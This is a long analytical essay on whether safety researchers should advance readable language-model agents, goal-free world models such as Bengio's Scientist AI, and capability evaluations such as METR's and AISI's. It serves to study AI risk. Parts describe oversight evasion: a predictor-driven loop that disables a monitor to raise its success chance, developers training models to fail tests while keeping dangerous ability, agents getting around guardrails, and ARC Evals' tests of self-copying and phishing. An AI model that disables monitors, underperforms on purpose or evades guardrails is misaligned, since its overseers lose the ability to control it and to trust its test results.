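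Finally, people design the interfaces between the steps. In the date bug example, one call to the model could list everything that uses parse(), another could propose an edit, and a third could check it. Each would pass ordinary text to the next, so an overseer could correct the list or assign the check to a different model. End-to-end optimisation trains all the parts together for the final result, so the messages between them may not keep their plain meaning.

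All of this compares agents of equal ability. But a company can put the same planning procedure around its largest model, which makes the agent more capable without making the model inside it any safer. The readable agent can reduce risk by replacing a larger model, but only if developers hold off on using the larger model, at least for a while.

Christiano also hoped that readable agents could lead to trustworthy systems more capable than people. A model usually answers better after reasoning in steps, so developers could train it to give those better answers without the steps, then have the improved model reason in steps again. An overseer would reward each action for the action itself, not its consequences. But each round moves some of the reasoning out of the readable text and into the model.

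### The limits of Christiano's argument

Christiano was ambivalent about the net effect of improving agents. He tentatively guessed that it was positive, partly because he expected slower progress later to offset some of the acceleration. But better agents would also attract investment and leave less time to prepare. He would "strongly discourage" anyone from accelerating agents as a way to improve safety, because capability researchers would find and use the same improvements anyway. He used the argument mainly to support sharing information about what agents can do.

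The argument also applies only to some language-model agents. In a comment on the post, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, predicted that developers would train agents end to end in complicated, game-like environments. These would still be language-model agents, but much of their planning would happen inside the model. He considered this one of the worst ways to build AI if the aim is to align it, and suggested that Christiano endorse only agents that divide tasks into readable parts.

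Another commenter cited Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, as evidence that such scaffolds work. Its developers had found that it performed worse when they removed parts of the scaffold. Habryka accepted the example but suspected that OpenAI would get the same result with reinforcement learning and a much simpler scaffold.

Christiano revised the post to clarify that he meant progress in understanding and scaffolding agents, not in optimising them end to end. He guessed that end-to-end optimisation would improve performance only marginally, if at all. That guess now looks wrong, since observers credit reinforcement learning with the recent gains in coding. He also predicted that models optimised end to end would still use steps that at least look comprehensible.

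### Ought and process supervision

Ought, a nonprofit research organisation, had already built a product on a similar idea. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) distinguishes two ways to improve an AI system. Outcome supervision rewards good final results, while process supervision checks that each step is sensible. For example, someone deciding whether to take iron supplements might search for studies, discard those that involved very different people or had a high risk of bias, and summarise the rest. A person can check each of these steps without waiting years to see whether the supplements helped.

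The main practical appeal of process supervision is that it can be used for tasks such as long-range forecasting and policy, where results come too late to train on. Ought also expected it to be safer, because training that doesn't reward outcomes gives a system no incentive to game outcome measures.

A planner with separate parts may still be unreadable. In MuZero, a system that plays Go and chess, one network predicts the next state from the current state and an action, much as a world model would. But training optimises all the networks together to earn reward, so, as Ought points out, the predicted states need not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

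Ought applied process supervision in Elicit, its research assistant for finding and summarising academic papers. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how the developers improved Elicit. They divided a task into a few steps, ran it on papers for which they knew the correct answers, and inspected a record of every call to the model. If Elicit misidentified the placebo in a drug trial, the record showed whether it had picked the wrong passage or misread the right one. The developers then reworked the failed step and tried again.

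On papers held back for testing, accuracy at describing placebos rose from 25% with a simpler program to 65%. Accuracy also rose from 53% to 70% at assessing whether patients had followed their treatment, and from 38% to 69% at answering questions about language-processing papers.

These results show that readable steps help developers find and fix errors. They are weaker evidence for Ought's larger hope, because the developers always had the correct answers, whereas process supervision is meant to work where nobody has them. In addition, most of the gain came from helping the model handle long documents, which later models may do well without help.

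Reppert and colleagues thought process supervision was ahead at the time only because models were too weak to do complex tasks in one go. They expected outcome-based training to "eventually crush" it unless infrastructure improved. Ought's explanation was that developers can almost always raise a score by adjusting all the parts of a system together, but the parts then lose their separate meanings. Language processing and computer vision had both already moved to this approach. Ought therefore wanted developers to know how to build readable systems before early advanced AI caused trouble, so that they would have something to switch to.

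Elicit became an independent company in 2023 with $9 million from investors, according to Data Phoenix's *Elicit becomes a public benefit corporation after raising $9M in seed funding*. It presumably now faces more of the commercial pressure that Ought described.

### Advocates of language-model agents

In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini went further than Christiano. They want researchers to put resources into language-model agents instead of traditional reinforcement learning agents, and call this an especially effective way to reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

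Proponents of readable planners take their main examples from Smallville, a simulated town whose residents are language-model agents. The program stores each resident's observations, goals and plans as English sentences, and feeds the relevant ones to the model when it plans that resident's day. One resident, Sam Moore, wakes up intending to run in a local election and spends the day asking neighbours for votes. People can read his memory file to find out why.

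Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also think that giving agents goals in plain English avoids many training errors. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a reinforcement learning agent got points for hitting targets along the course, so it learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. A language-model agent told to win the race would have no reason to do this if its model follows the instruction as intended. But if the developer trained the model with a flawed reward, the same kind of error could reappear inside the model.

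To show what is at stake, they start from Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI, given that someone builds AGI:

$$0.4 \times 0.65 \times 0.4 \times 0.95 \approx 10\%$$

The factors are the chances that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones, that some systems then seek power, that they permanently disempower humanity, and that this disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language-model agents greatly reduce the first and third and moderately reduce the second. If "greatly" means tenfold and "moderately" means by half, the risk falls to about 0.05%. If the reductions are only 50% and 25%, the risk is 1.9%, almost 40 times higher. The sizes of these reductions are judgments, so the calculation mostly shows how much the risk estimate depends on them.

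The model inside an agent might have its own goals and hide them in its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that nobody tells the model that its outputs control an agent, so it would not know how to steer one. They add that it would have to store any long-term scheme in the agent's memory, where people could read it. The first reply works for Smallville, which used an ordinary chat model, but it fails for a model trained to act as an agent.

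Another critic, Yum, objects that reliably following instructions also makes an agent more useful to malicious people. Kirk-Giannini shares many of Yum's concerns, but answers that the original claim was only about humans losing control of AI. A safety researcher deciding whether to advance such agents has to consider both misuse and loss of control.

Seth Herd, who studied the brain mechanisms of complex thought before turning to AI alignment, is more hesitant. In *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* (2023), Herd wrote that agents that take goals and do much of their thinking in English offer the most realistic chance of alignment. One reason is that companies will probably build them anyway, so their safety methods would take little extra effort. Herd acknowledged that these agents could bring AGI sooner, that their text might not match the processing behind it, and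 that their transcripts would be too long for people to read.

Herd's *System 2 alignment* (2025) proposes a review that relies less on honest transcripts. Before an agent acts or changes its goals, a fresh copy of the model would check the proposal against written rules, spending more effort on important decisions. Herd expects this to work somewhat even if the agent's written reasoning is misleading, because the reviewer judges what the agent is about to do.

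In *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop*, Herd (2026) considers improving models' ability to notice their own mistakes and organise their thinking. Herd thinks this could be good for safety overall, even though it would make AI more capable, but adds, "I'm not advocating for this". On a page summarising this research, Herd increasingly suspects that people should actively build human-like language-model agents. Herd has not yet helped to build them because the idea hasn't been criticised carefully enough to rule out wishful thinking.

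### Three claims that need separate evidence

Arguments for readable planners often combine three claims: readable plans help overseers, better planning makes plans more readable, and outside research can influence which design becomes dominant. Each could be true without the others. If readable plans help overseers but better planning does not make plans more readable, safety researchers should work on readability and leave planning ability to companies. If outside researchers cannot influence which design becomes dominant, they would do better to build tools for inspecting the plans that commercial agents already write.

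The claim that readable plans help overseers is the easiest to test. Researchers could show one group an agent's plans and actions, show another group only its actions, and count how many harmful actions each group stops. If the plans made no difference, or falsely reassured people, the claim would be wrong for that agent. Researchers could also edit the plan before the agent acts. If they replace "change parse()" with "add a default value" and the agent changes parse() anyway, the plan was not controlling its behavior.

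Better planning could make plans clearer by dividing tasks into more sensible steps. Herd also cites a study in which AI models repeatedly checked claims they had already verified, while people reasoned more briefly, so better-organised thinking might be easier to follow. But a stronger model needs fewer written steps. Christiano accepted that as a model learned to answer questions of any given difficulty at once, its written reasoning on them would become less faithful. The model that Thangarajah and colleagues fine-tuned on planned runs did well with no written plan. Researchers could test whether better planning makes plans clearer by asking people to read plans from weaker and stronger planners, on both easy and difficult tasks, and predict what each agent will do next. The claim would be false if their predictions got no better as the planners improved.

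The influence of outside research is harder to establish. Ought believed that impressive results could shift researchers' habits and tastes towards readable systems, and that laws might help. Christiano was more sceptical that individual ideas make much difference, noting that people had independently discovered step-by-step reasoning several times within two months of GPT-3's release. Another commenter saw no need to promote language-model agents because no other route to powerful AI looked nearly as easy.

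If developers would have chosen the same readable design anyway, the outside work did not influence them, however popular the design became. It would be a stronger refutation if outsiders produced a readable planner that matched its rivals on performance and cost, and developers kept using opaque planners even after those had caused serious accidents.

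## The case for building world models that predict but do not act

Even when people can read an AI planner's plans, the planner still pursues a goal, so they have to catch bad plans before it acts on them. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Cohen and colleagues instead propose an AI system with no goals, which they call Scientist AI. It would explain and predict events, and people would decide what to do about them. On this view, safety researchers should advance world modeling but withhold the goals and autonomy that turn a predictor into an agent.

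Bengio and his co-authors divide agency into intelligence, goals and affordances (the actions available to a system). They argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most of the danger. Their proposed Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and its only action would be to report probabilities.

### How Scientist AI would work

Scientist AI has two components. A world model generates theories of what causes what, and gives more weight to theories that are simple and fit the data. An inference machine, which is a neural network, then answers questions by approximating an average over those theories:

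$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\,P(y \mid x, T)$$

Suppose two theories explain the evidence about a drug equally well, but one gives a 60% chance that the drug damages the liver and the other gives 2%. Scientist AI would average the two and output 31%. A model trained in the ordinary way might arbitrarily settle on the second theory and output 2%.

The training data would separate facts from claims. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues give the example of an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would learn to repeat them. Scientist AI would treat each claim only as evidence that somebody wrote it, and would estimate separately whether the Earth is flat.

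Training would also never reward a prediction for what happens after people read it, a property the designers call consequence invariance. A system rewarded for its long-run accuracy might learn to make the world easier to predict. A forecast can also cause the outcome it predicts, as when a prediction that a bank will fail starts a run on the bank. One remedy is to ask what would happen if nobody saw the forecast, but the answer is less useful to people who intend to act on it.

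Scientists could use the system to choose experiments that would best distinguish between theories. It could also serve as a guardrail for other AI agents by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high.

Bengio and colleagues also expect the method in their 2025 proposal to need much less real-world data than current training, because describing how the world works is simpler than answering every question about it. The rules of Go, for example, fit on a page, and a network can learn to play well from games simulated with those rules. If they are right, the method would also be valuable to companies that build agents.

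### What LawZero has produced

Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build Scientist AI. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reported that LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026 and had not decided what its eventual product would be. Its immediate aim was to build a guardrail that could be attached to other companies' models. That month, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and testing parts of the system. In late November, LawZero's *Research* page listed several papers but no released model.

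The most substantial of LawZero's publications is a formal safety case. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

Randomly initialised predictors can be grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If $R$ is one in a billion and $C$ is a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

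The proof takes only a few lines, so the argument depends on whether $C$ and $R$ are really small. They plausibly are, because causing a catastrophe would take many false reassurances that all fit together. Few random predictors would give them, and training would not reward them. But nobody has measured either number for a real system. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the case as resting on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them. It also sets requirements for separating facts from claims in the training data but does not supply a finished method.

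A more practical concern is that LawZero may finish Scientist AI too late for it to matter. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, says critics worry about this because frontier models are improving so quickly and cost so much to match.

### Requiring a proof before an action

A world model can also restrict what another system does. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a family of designs that combine a world model with a safety specification and a verifier. The specification states what must not happen, or limits how likely it may be. The verifier checks whether the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The world model can be incomplete, but it should cover every effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate the danger.

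Suppose a controller fills an outdoor water tank whose level is 20 cm below the rim. Rain could make it overflow. The available data fit two models of the weather, one with light rain and one with heavy rain. The specification is that no action may raise the chance of an overflow by more than one percentage point compared with doing nothing. The verifier therefore allows an action $a$ only if

$$\max_m \left[P_m(\text{overflow} \mid a) - P_m(\text{overflow} \mid \text{nothing})\right] \le 0.01,$$

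where $m$ ranges over the two models. With invented numbers, the results are:

| Water added | Chance of overflow, light-rain model | Chance of overflow, heavy-rain model | Largest increase | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.4% | – | – |
| 5 cm | 0.3% | 1.0% | 0.6 points | Allow |
| 10 cm | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2 points | Refuse |

A guardrail that averaged the two models with equal weight would estimate an increase of 0.85 points for the last action and allow it. Bengio and his co-authors would guard against such mistakes by using stricter thresholds when the estimates are uncertain.

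The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the models. If neither includes a drainpipe that sometimes empties into the tank, the tank may overflow even though the verifier's calculation is correct. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) warns that even accurate prediction does not establish safety, because errors in sensing, memory or control can also lead to unsafe decisions.

Checking two models of a tank is easy, but checking a neural network that controls a power grid may be impossible by direct calculation. In *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann suggests having AI search for a certificate, a mathematical object that implies the system is safe. A certificate can be very difficult to find, but a small, trusted program can check one with little computation.

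### ARIA's change of direction

Ammann directs Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that Dalrymple led before her. Its aim in 2024 was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeepers" that check such guarantees.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have paid a team to develop specialised AI for this purpose. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

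Ammann explains that by May 2026, timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme is backing eight new projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.

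The cancellation supports the argument that safety researchers should leave crowded capability work to companies. ARIA had the money and a selection process under way, but concluded that its own team would add little.

ARIA will release the new tools openly, and Dalrymple hopes frontier developers will use them to train models. Proofs would be harder for a model to cheat on than tests, because a proof covers every case and tests cover only the cases somebody wrote. Under the accounting rule, this makes adoption more likely but also increases the acceleration, because models that learn to write proofs may get better at other kinds of reasoning.

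### How a predictor becomes a planner

A good predictor is already most of a planner. Suppose someone has access to a function, predict, that gives an honest probability for any statement. A short program could use it to fix the date bug:

```
goal = "all 242 tests pass within the hour"
repeat until the goal is reached or the hour is over:
    situation = the code and the latest test results
    options = 10 possible actions from a language model
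    for each option:
        score = predict(goal, given situation and option)
    carry out the option with the highest score
```

The predictor might give edit A a 3% chance of success and edit B 94%. The program would apply edit B, read the results and continue. The predictor still has no goals, but the program supplies a goal and the means to act, so together they have all three parts of agency.

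This does not require many predictions. With ten options at each step, the program above needs only 50 queries to choose five actions, because each query estimates the probability of eventual success after one immediate action. Evaluating every possible sequence of five actions would mean comparing 100,000 sequences. To estimate these probabilities well, the predictor must predict what the program will do next, but a good predictor of agents should be able to do that.

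A commenter on the LessWrong post for *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* similarly argues that a chess model that classifies moves by quality becomes a player as soon as someone uses its outputs to choose moves. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes world models intended from the start both to support safety guarantees and to make planning more efficient.

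Bengio and his co-authors accept that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent, even by accident. They mainly want to prevent a model from developing goals that nobody gave it or noticed. The goal in the program above, by contrast, is on the first line, where anyone can read it. Bengio argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the design, that predictors with goals of their own are an exponentially small share of all possible predictors, so training is unlikely to produce one by accident.

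But a visible goal can still lead to dangerous behavior. Suppose disabling a monitor that might halt the program would raise the chance of success from 94% to 96%. An honest predictor would report 96%, and the program would disable the monitor. According to the 2025 proposal itself, asking for plans could bring back risks of this kind.

Its designers would therefore add a guardrail, one more line in the program that rejects any option with too high a predicted chance of harm. An honest predictor helps because it would predict the danger of disabling the monitor as well as the benefit. Wiblin reports that Bengio now believes the same predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. However, the 2026 safety case does not cover such agents, which LawZero is still researching. Anyone who controls the program could also delete the guardrail.

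Bengio and colleagues say that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent may get around it. To use Scientist AI as a guardrail for other agents, LawZero would therefore have to keep its predictor at least as capable as frontier agents, and anyone who obtained that predictor could use it to build a frontier planner.

### What this implies for publishing predictors

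Fornasiere and colleagues write that access to Scientist AI will need to be "restricted and regulated". They are optimistic that a public version would need only to limit users to factual questions and bar questions about how agents behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make LSD. Another copy of the system could filter out these questions and others likely to cause harm.

Neither limit would stop the program above. Whether an edit will make all the tests pass is a factual question, much like whether a spacecraft will reach orbit, which Scientist AI should answer. The harm filter could miss a harmful plan divided into innocent-looking queries. To catch one, it would probably need to see each user's earlier queries. The 2026 design allows this, although the predictor itself keeps no memory between questions.

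None of these controls would work if the developer released the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, because anyone could then run the loop without a filter. A predictor that runs only on its developer's computers is safer to offer, because the developer can keep records and refuse service. The risk of publishing the training method is somewhere in between, since others would first have to pay for their own training. Methods for detecting hidden goals in a predictor would be much less useful to someone building a planner.

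Language models can already make the predictions for such a loop, so a new predictor adds danger only if it predicts better than they do. LawZero has probably added little danger so far because it has not released a competitive model, but the risk would be greatest if the project succeeded.

A world model of one system is much less useful for planning in general than a general predictor is, because a model of the water tank can help plan only for that tank. Bengio and his co-authors think predictors specialised in one field may be enough for most scientific research, at least for now. Researchers who want the benefits of world models without accelerating agent planning much could start with specialised models. They would still have to choose carefully which systems to model, because an attacker could use an accurate model of a power grid to work out which substations to disable.

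## The case for measuring agents, and why measuring them well can improve them

Safety researchers can measure the agents that companies have built without building planners or world models themselves. Developers and governments act on what they believe agents can do. If a company thinks its model could not help anyone break into a network, it will probably spend little on protecting the model from theft, and a government that agrees will not ask it to spend more.

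The difficulty is that testing a model well requires building a good agent around it. A capable model can fail a long task because its scaffold is poor, so evaluators who want to find the model's limits have to improve the scaffold, and they may design a better agent than any that existed before.

### Why better information could reduce risk

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Paul Christiano argues for sharing information about agents. He would share tests, results, accounts of what agents do well and badly, and even small improvements in agent design when these are hard to separate from the results. He helped set up ARC Evals, the team that later became METR, so he is not neutral, though he says he backed the team because he already held this view.

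Debates about security at AI companies often come down to how much harm a stolen model could do, which depends on its abilities. Christiano expects government policy to depend on the same facts, unless an obvious disaster comes first. Even a cautious developer can fail by underestimating a model, for example by assuming it cannot tell a test from real use. Christiano thinks realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent.

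Sharing measurements of agents also speeds up their development, because impressive results attract investment and a clear account of agents' weaknesses helps researchers fix them. Christiano's "wild guess" is that the benefits of sharing are 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from this acceleration. If better information removed 20% of the risk, for instance, the acceleration would add back 2% to 4% of the original risk.

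He thinks the downside is small for several reasons. Many people are already scaling up AI as fast as they can and are running short of chips and trained staff, so extra enthusiasm achieves little. People who work with language models every day have a good sense of what the models can do, so published results mostly inform outsiders, including policymakers. Progress had also come mainly from larger and more efficient models, which developers can build without knowing in detail what current ones get wrong. Finally, he expects earlier investment to slow progress later.

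Companies now spend so much that one more impressive result can hardly change their plans, so the point about enthusiasm is stronger than it was in 2023. The point about scale is weaker, because developers now train agents by reinforcement learning on large numbers of tasks and can use a published list of failures to choose which tasks to add.

Christiano's ratio also depends on people acting on what they learn. If governments and developers responded only a tenth as much as he expects, the benefits would be between half as large as the harms and equal to them.

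### The elicitation dilemma

In its guidelines on elicitation, or getting a model to show its full ability, METR (2024) explains why testing a model as it comes is not enough. Someone could steal the model and improve it. Users of a popular model will try many prompts and tools that the evaluators did not. A developer could have trained the model to fail the test while leaving the dangerous ability mostly intact.

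The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, reports in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* that elicitation techniques can improve a model as much as training it with 5 to 20 times more compute. Evaluators who leave out these techniques could declare a dangerous model safe. But if they discover and publish such a technique, any developer can use it to get the same improvement without buying the extra compute.

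Critics of METR and similar groups say that evaluators inevitably do harm, either by missing what agents can do and giving people unwarranted confidence, or by competing in public to make agents better. They point out that people kept finding new abilities in older models for years after release. If the same happens with current models, one that passes a safety test today may already be well past the danger threshold the test was meant to detect.

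Defenders reply that developers' own training now draws out most of what a model can do on tasks with checkable answers, and that evaluators' scaffolds add little. They also see models fail in ways that look like shallow thinking, which scaffolds can do little to fix. Some accept that agents could do much better on messy tasks with no clear right answer, where developers have trained them less.

### How much a scaffold changes the result

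METR's own work supports the defenders. METR (2024) tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering hard questions. With the same basic scaffold, the success rate rose from 5% for the raw model to 30% for the version OpenAI had trained to follow instructions and use tools. METR then spent considerable effort improving the scaffold. It added tools for browsing and editing files, and had the model propose eight actions at each step while a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best. These changes raised the success rate only to 38%, a gain that was not statistically significant.

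The comparison probably overstates the benefit of OpenAI's training, since METR spent only a day or two making the raw model work as an agent. It may also understate what a determined team could do, because METR had limited ability to fine-tune GPT-4 and left many obvious techniques untried. The small gain should worry evaluators less than the poor results of two popular open-source agents. AutoGPT and a version of ReAct from the software library LangChain both did noticeably worse than METR's basic agent with the same model. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again, so even small differences in how people build such a loop can make a model seem less capable than it is.

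Better scaffolds have sometimes improved agents' performance substantially. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best outside scaffolds in late 2024 raised average success on the coding benchmark SWE-bench by almost 40% compared with the best model in a minimal ReAct loop. By late 2025, AISI saw signs that the gap was closing, but it could not tell whether this was because scaffolds mattered less, the benchmark had become too easy, or scaffold designers had not yet caught up with newer models.

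METR (2026) tested whether its simple scaffolds still perform as well as commercial ones. It compared ReAct with Anthropic's Claude Code on Claude Opus 4.5, and Triframe with OpenAI's Codex on GPT-5. Triframe is METR's own planning scaffold, in which copies of the model give advice, propose several actions and rate them before the agent takes the best. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Code gave a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex gave a longer one than Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

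This is partly because Claude Code and Codex normally have a user to consult, while METR's tests have none. GPT-5 often finished by offering to do more work, even though no user was there to respond. Planning could also hurt performance. In one run, Opus 4.5 worked through a four-step plan in Claude Code, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

Scaffolds mattered much more in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, a controlled comparison by Starace (2026). GAIA is a set of questions that require an assistant to search the web, read files and reason in several steps. Starace ran five models on 139 of them, three times each, with three scaffolds: ReAct, one that wrote a full plan before acting, and one that divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. The table gives the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold on the harder questions, in percentage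 points. A software fault spoiled some of the Claude runs, so the results appear with and without them.

| Model | Gap, counting failed runs as wrong | Gap, leaving out runs with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 6 |

Starace had predicted that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models. This was true of the Claude models on the easier questions, but on the harder ones Opus had the largest gap between scaffolds, scoring 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater.

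Planning may not explain that gap. The ReAct agent had a different web tool and no text editor, while the two planning scaffolds shared the same tools and helped Opus by similar amounts. Starace also switched off the models' built-in reasoning to save money, so a written plan may have replaced thinking the models would normally do.

These results are consistent with each other if a poor scaffold hides a lot of a model's ability but an elaborate scaffold works little better than a competent one, at least on tasks that developers train for. Evaluators could then avoid most false reassurance without building the best agent in the world. There is much less evidence about tasks that developers have neglected, which might include some of the most dangerous ones.

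### False reassurance from small budgets, faulty tests and old models

Evaluators can also find hidden ability by letting an agent work for longer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in the same ReAct scaffold, with 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and most published tests allow between a tenth and a thousandth as many. The scaffold summarised earlier work when the record grew too long, and let the model revise and resubmit its answer. McFadyen and colleagues chose simple methods, so their results are a lower bound on what the models can do.

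Performance on difficult mathematics and command-line tasks kept rising well past the usual token limits, and newer models generally scored higher at large budgets. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the effect is especially large on hacking tasks. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same chance of completing tasks that take about 14 hours. Ability also appeared to grow about 60% faster at the larger budget.

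AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* puts the average cost of a run with a 50-million-token limit at around $10, which an attacker could easily afford. About 8% of the tasks in that study became solvable only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so evaluators who stopped at 10 million would have missed them.

Testing agents with a larger budget therefore reduces false reassurance without requiring a new agent design, and developers would learn little from the published result that they could not learn by spending the same money. But a larger budget does not always improve results. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model reached its limit within the usual budget. METR likewise saw almost no change when it gave Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code. AISI suspects that extra compute helps most when an agent can check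 its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit.

Benchmark scores are sometimes wrong because of flaws in the test. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read the records of agents acting as airline customer-service staff in the τ-Bench benchmark. Errors and ambiguities in the tasks had led evaluators to underestimate by nearly 50% how often agents could complete a task on all five of five attempts. Kirgis and colleagues also list a scoring bug that caused METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. Reading the records can also expose overestimates, as when agents found the answers to hacking challenges in online blogs. Correcting these mistakes improves the measurement without making any agent more capable.

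A more basic problem is that much of the academic literature tests outdated models. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that test language models. They compared the models with the best available at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind, a third more than the distance from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year. The median gap was only 3.52 points in papers that stated when the tests took place, so the larger figure depends partly on estimated dates.

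Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general. Among papers on reasoning models, only 21.2% stated anywhere in the text whether reasoning was switched on. Their audit does not measure how much better the same models would have done with better scaffolds. Its example of a scaffold's effect compares two different models, so it cannot isolate that effect. But the audit does show how easily a policymaker could read a current paper and learn what an outdated system could do.

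### Ways to measure agents without improving them

Evaluators can publish a minimal scaffold and use it for every model. Anyone can then check the results, and developers learn almost nothing about agent design. METR did this in 2024 when it released the code for the two simplest agents in its GPT-4 experiment. AISI, which already shared its testing toolkit, Inspect, announced in June 2026 that it was releasing more of its research software. Evaluators who use a minimal scaffold can't claim to have found the limit of a model's ability, so their tests can prove that an agent is dangerous but not that it is safe.

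A strong scaffold that evaluators keep private comes closer to the limit, but outsiders have to trust that it is strong, and evaluators learn less from each other. AISI found that elicitation methods were inconsistent and often did not transfer between models, and it wants common practices across the safety, security and "broader capabilities communities". Sharing methods this way would help evaluators, but it would also give their best techniques to the people most able to build stronger agents with them. Private scaffolds can also be stolen. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026, including the theft of a key for accessing public models, though it believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information.

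Evaluators who test inside the developer get access to models before release and perhaps to the company's own scaffolds, which METR expected in 2024 to be significantly better than METR's. Nothing from the tests needs to reach competitors. But the evaluators depend on the company for access and may be unable to publish everything they find. The company can also learn from them how to get more out of its model, though this matters less if its engineers already know more about elicitation than the evaluators do.

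METR's 2024 guidelines let evaluators estimate undiscovered ability instead of building an agent that displays it. Evaluators first sort an agent's failures into spurious and real ones. A failure is spurious if, for example, the scaffold cuts off the instructions or the model refuses a task that a little extra training would make it accept. Evaluators can count such a run as a success. They try to fix real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea, on practice tasks, but don't correct any that remain in the final test. They then add a safety margin for improvements that other people might find, and state that they know of no easy way to make the agent perform much better.

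This limits how much agent design evaluators have to do, but makes their results less precise. METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way and called its recommendations informed guesses. Choosing the margin is especially hard. AISI's estimate of agents' ability on hacking tasks grew sevenfold with a larger budget. AISI had earlier estimated that this ability doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a sevenfold increase takes about 13 months, so a six-month margin would have been less than half of what was needed. A company that wants to release its model also has an incentive to argue for a small margin.

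The last option is to publish results without methods. AISI does this for its most dangerous tests, withholding details that could help someone misuse a model. Readers can learn that an ability exists but not whether the test was good, so they cannot easily tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test. Withholding the method also doesn't stop people from being inspired by the result.

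### What ARC Evals withheld and what METR publishes now

For *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), ARC Evals built agents around models such as GPT-4 and gave them 12 tasks, from searching Wikipedia to running a phishing campaign. It wanted to find out how close agents were to acquiring resources, copying themselves and adapting to new problems without help.

In an accompanying statement, ARC Evals acknowledged that such work could speed up the development of agents. The creator of AutoGPT had told the team that the project was inspired by a description of ARC Evals' earlier tests in a document OpenAI published about GPT-4. ARC Evals thought someone would soon have built a similar agent anyway, because LangChain's developers had worked independently and started earlier. Even so, a description without code or transcripts from ARC Evals had been enough to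 prompt a popular agent.

ARC Evals omitted complete transcripts and detailed accounts of its agents' strengths and weaknesses from the 2023 report. According to Christiano, it also omitted the details of how the agents worked. Safety researchers could ask for more, and the team planned to share some of the material with AI companies and policymakers. The team thought fuller publication would probably have reduced risk, but some people who reviewed a draft had significant concerns, so it chose caution for the time being. Christiano thought it should eventually share much more.

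Keeping the design private did not stop others from repeating the work. *Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents* describes a new agent that reproduced the results. This suggests that a competent programmer could supply most of what the withheld scaffold contained, so withholding it provided little protection, and publishing it would probably have done little harm.

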